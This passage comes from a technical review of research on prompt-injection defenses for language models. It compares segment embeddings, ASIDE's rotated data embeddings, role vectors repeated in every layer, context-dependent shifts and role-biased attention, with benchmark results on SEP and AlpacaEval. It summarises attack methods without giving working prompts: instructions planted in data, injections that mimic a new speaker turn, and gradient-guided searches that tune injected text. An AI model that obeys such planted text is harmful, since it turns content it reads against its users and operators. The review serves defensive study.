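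Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 50,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained a planted instruction. They then tested it on prompts whose data part contained an instruction to output a certain word. The model resisted 50.6% of these instructions when special tokens separated the parts of the prompt, and 66.4% when segment embeddings were added as well. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test in which another model compares replies with reference answers, hardly changed, going from 72.7 to 72.1.

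When the training data did include planted instructions, special tokens alone reached 99.2%, and segment embeddings raised this to 99.8%. The difference was larger when the planted text appeared in places the training had not covered, with 82.9% for special tokens alone and 90.3% with segment embeddings. Wu and colleagues suspect that tags become weaker signals in long contexts, but they tested only single exchanges.

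### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation where segment embeddings use addition. Their method has two roles, instructions and data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1)$$

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. This holds for every pair $(x_1, x_2)$, because $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1$ is always zero. Each word therefore has two perpendicular versions of equal length, and the model needs no new weights.

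The same weights can now process a word differently depending on its source. For example, a key matrix row of (1, 0) picks out the first number of the pair, which is 3 if the word is part of an instruction and −1 if it is data. With $R$ for the rotation and $W$ for any weight matrix, $W(Rx) = (WR)x$, so the first layer in effect applies a second matrix, $WR$, to data. Adding a role vector $s$ instead shifts the result by the same amount for every word, since $W(x+s) = Wx + Ws$, and later computation has to use that shift to treat the sources differently.

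The model didn't see rotated embeddings in pretraining, so it has to be trained to use them. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, again without planted instructions. They trained the comparison models on the same data, with special tokens around each part and a written explanation of which part was which.

Their main test is SEP, a benchmark of instruction-data separation with 9,160 examples. Each example includes an unrelated request that leaves a recognisable word in the reply if the model carries it out. The request appears once in the instruction part, where the model should carry it out, and once in the data part, where it should not. The separation score is

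$$S = \frac{\text{requests carried out as instructions but not as data}}{\text{requests carried out as instructions}}$$

If a model carries out 60 of 100 requests as instructions, and 15 of those 60 also as data, it scores 45/60, or 75%. The table shows separation scores and AlpacaEval scores for four of the six models:

| Model | Separation: ordinary / segment embeddings / ASIDE | AlpacaEval: ordinary / segment embeddings / ASIDE |
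|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 / 68.5 / 81.0 | 80.3 / 83.3 / 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 / 62.2 / 80.9 | 81.3 / 84.3 / 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 / 41.9 / 64.1 | 85.3 / 89.1 / 83.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 / 34.7 / 71.4 | 76.3 / 84.0 / 76.1 |

Across all six, ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Segment embeddings brought no consistent gain.

A model can score well just by rarely carrying out requests. If it ignores the source and carries out each request with probability $q$, independently in the two positions, its expected score is $1-q$. This matters for Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain. With ASIDE, it carried out only 25.3% of the requests in the instruction part, compared with 45.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that ignored the source could score about 75% at that rate. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's lower rate to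 the measure, since its AlpacaEval score did not fall. The objection doesn't apply to Qwen3 8B, which carried out 66.3% of the requests in the instruction part. A model that ignored the source would score about 34% at that rate, and Qwen3 8B scored 71.4%.

Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and separation was highest at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, the data version of a word is the negative of its instruction version, so both lie on the same line.

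ASIDE also lowered the average rate at which the six models followed planted instructions, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the kind of test Wu and colleagues used. ASIDE made no difference on one of the four tests that put the hostile request in the user's text.

Training on planted instructions can have a much larger effect, even without marks on individual tokens. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) reports results for StruQ, a fine-tuning method that combines special separators with such examples. Llama3-8B-Instruct followed 79.1% of the requests in the data part of SEP before this training and 0.4% after it. ASIDE's advantage is that it improves separation without such examples.

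### Repeating the signal in every layer

A mark at the input may fade as successive layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a role vector before every layer and once more after the last. With $x_{i,\ell}$ for the state of token $i$ at the input to layer $\ell$, the new state is

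$$x'_{i,\ell} = x_{i,\ell} + S_\ell[r_i]$$

Each layer has its own table $S_\ell$. With three roles, this adds 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 weights to Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.005% of the total. Kariyappa and Suh compare this per-layer design to position signals, which early transformers added once at the input and RoPE applies in every layer.

They trained all their models on planted instructions, after which special tokens, segment embeddings and the new method all resisted simple handwritten attacks almost perfectly. To find a difference, they used an automated search with full access to the weights, which keeps adjusting the planted text until the model is likely to obey. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks:

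| Model and training | Special tokens | Segment embeddings | Role vector in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

"Preference" stands for direct preference optimisation. Each row compares the three signals under the same training and search. The search ran for 200 steps against the preference-trained models and 50 against the others, so the two kinds of training are harder to compare.

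Repeating the vector also gave the highest separation scores on SEP. General ability declined only slightly in most cases, but the win rate of the supervised Llama-3.1-8B fell by 4.2%. On SEP, that model and the supervised Qwen2.5-7B carried out fewer requests in the instruction part than versions with no training on planted instructions.

Kariyappa and Suh first gave the role vectors small random starting values, which worked for the Llama models but not for Qwen, whose internal states are much larger. Making the starting values five times as large improved Qwen's resistance, so the original vectors were evidently too small to have much effect on it.

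### Marks that depend on the context

Segment embeddings shift every word of a message in the same direction. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao et al., 2025) adds a second shift that depends on the text. A small attention layer summarises each part of the prompt, using a mask to keep the parts separate, and a second layer lets information pass between the summaries. The model scales the result by a learned factor and adds it to the token and segment embeddings. This makes the model 1.67% larger and 3.9% slower.

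They trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary examples and tried each shift alone and both together. All four versions had special tokens around each part of the prompt:

| Added to the token embeddings | Planted instructions followed | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.7% | 84.2 |
| Fixed role vector | 33.4% | 78.6 |
| Context-dependent shift | 44.7% | 86.0 |
| Both | 26.3% | 83.6 |

The fixed vector adds more resistance, and the context-dependent shift makes up most of the loss in ability. In conversations with tools, the fixed vector alone gave no benefit. Models followed 57.5% of the planted instructions with it and 56.7% without it. With both shifts, they followed 44.9%.

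Studies of segment embeddings also disagree about their effects. Ma and colleagues found that the embeddings clearly increased resistance to planted instructions but lowered ability by more than five points, whereas Wu and colleagues had found almost no loss. Zverev and colleagues, using the same base model and the same four kinds of planted instruction, found hardly any gain in resistance. Their model followed 43.3% of the planted instructions with ordinary fine-tuning and 42.1% with segment embeddings, though its AlpacaEval scores rose. The studies used different training data and settings, so the effect of segment embeddings seems to depend heavily on how developers train them.

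### Letting the role control attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine role vectors at the input with a direct change to attention. Each token gets one of four labels, for the operator, the model itself, the user or trusted data, and untrusted data. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the attention score becomes

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B[r_i, r_j]$$

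All layers and heads share the table $B$. Its values start at zero, except those for a token from the model or the user attending to untrusted data, which start at a large negative number. Like the bonus that *LaneRoPE* gives to a writer's own stream, these values change attention weights by a constant factor, whatever the text contains.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same four base models on the same planted instructions without the new components, to separate the effect of the design from that of the training data. Both versions followed fewer than 1% of the planted instructions on a held-out part of the training benchmark. On unfamiliar classification tasks, the versions without the new components followed 2.3% to 17.8%, and those with them followed at most 0.05%.

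Much of this success comes from hiding the planted text from the model. In the training examples, the planted instruction was labeled untrusted but the document around it was labeled trusted, so the model could disregard everything untrusted and still do its task. In practice, the software can usually identify a web page as external but not pick out the planted sentence in it. If it labels the whole page as untrusted, the model largely loses access to the page, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

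General ability depended on first training the models to work with the labels, using 105,000 ordinary examples. On a scale where 50% means equal to the original model, Llama-3-8B scored 48.8% with this stage and 28.7% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the planted-instruction data gave a score of 58.1%.

### When instructions and data become separable

The argument for marking every token starts from what a single embedding can reveal. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, apply a standard result from statistics. If instructions and data are equally common, the lowest possible error in guessing a token's source from its vector is

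$$P_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the vectors of the two sources have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Suppose there are only two words, "write" and "cat", and "write" makes up 70% of instruction tokens and 20% of data tokens. TV is then 0.5, and the best guess of a token's source from its vector is wrong a quarter of the time. If each word instead has a different vector for each source, the distributions don't overlap and the error falls to zero.

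A transformer also has the surrounding tokens, so in principle it can find the latest role tag and copy that role to the tokens that follow. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions overlap for these deeper states. Their result shows that ordinary embeddings cannot guarantee that a model will tell roles apart, but leaves open how well a trained model can do it.

Zverev and colleagues tested how well linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B could tell instruction tokens from data tokens in 517 prompts. They built the prompts from a dataset in which half the examples had an instruction from elsewhere in place of the data, to make wording a less reliable clue to a token's role. In the ordinary model, probes could reliably separate the two types only after several layers. With segment embeddings, probe accuracy was perfect at the input but fell in later layers to about the same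 level as in the ordinary model. With ASIDE, it was perfect at the input and remained the highest of all the versions in later layers.

The probe's perfect accuracy at the input is expected, because both methods add the label there. Its accuracy at later layers is better evidence of what the model keeps. Even there, the probe may partly rely on other cues, since the template always puts the instruction before the data.

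The ordinary model's later layers reliably separate instructions from data, yet the model still carries out many requests in the data. The source of a text can therefore be readable from a model's states but have too little influence on its decisions.

### Whether the model uses the mark

Advocates of role embeddings hope that labeling every token will show the model who wrote it. Outside text can't forge the label, because the software assigns it regardless of what the text says. However, the model may not use the label. In ordinary training conversations, the label agrees with the tag, the position and usually the style, so the model can do well without it. Training may even teach the model to cancel the label in the first layers, because pretraining fitted the weights to unmarked embeddings. A network can easily learn to subtract a constant vector or reverse a rotation.

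When Zhang and colleagues set the attention table $B$ to zero after training but kept the role vectors, Llama-3-8B followed 72.0% of the planted instructions on the held-out part of the training benchmark. It had followed 0.7% with the table and 32.5% before any of this training. The role vectors still marked every planted token, but they did not protect the model. This model learned with the table in place and had little need for the role vectors, so the result doesn't show that they are useless in general. A model trained with the vectors alone would be a fairer test.

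To check whether the ASIDE model had learned to reverse the rotation, Zverev and colleagues compared its last-token states with those of the ordinary model on the same prompts. The cosine similarity began near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended at about 0.7. The model with segment embeddings passed 0.9 similarity to the ordinary model. The rotation therefore seems to have a larger lasting effect than segment embeddings, although separately trained models can also differ for other reasons.

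Changing the mark while keeping the words the same gives better evidence that the model uses the mark. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 SEP examples with the request in the data part and gave the request's tokens instruction embeddings. The ASIDE model then carried out the request almost twice as often. This shows that the mark affects the decision, but the swap also made the request stand out from the data around it, which might have drawn attention to it. It would help to rule this out if the model stopped following a genuine instruction that was given data embeddings, because standing out is unlikely to make a model ignore an instruction.

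In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on middle-layer states to detect whether a text is an instruction, then applied it to SEP examples with a request in the data. In the ordinary model, it flagged 39% of the request's tokens and 12% of all data tokens as instructions. With ASIDE, the figures were 15% and 5%. Part of the drop may come from the classifier, because all the non-instructions in its ASIDE training examples had rotated embeddings and it could have learned to detect the rotation. But even with ASIDE, it flagged text that reads like an instruction more often than other data, so marking the source reduced the influence of wording without removing it.

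Some of the planted instructions in these studies also imitate a change of speaker, as if the model had already answered and a new request had begun. When trained on ordinary data, Wu and colleagues' model resisted 7.2% of these with special tokens alone and 40.4% with segment embeddings added, so most still succeeded even with the embeddings.

No one seems to have applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues to any of these designs. Ye and colleagues put user messages inside tool tags and found that the tags did not outweigh the messages' style. Repeating the test with a tool label on every token would show whether a denser signal can. If the model uses the label to represent authorship, changing only the label should change both the probe's score and the model's answer when asked who wrote the text. The same test could cover the label for the model's own output. Wu and colleagues and Zhang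 and colleagues include this label but evaluate it only by measuring resistance to attacks and general ability.
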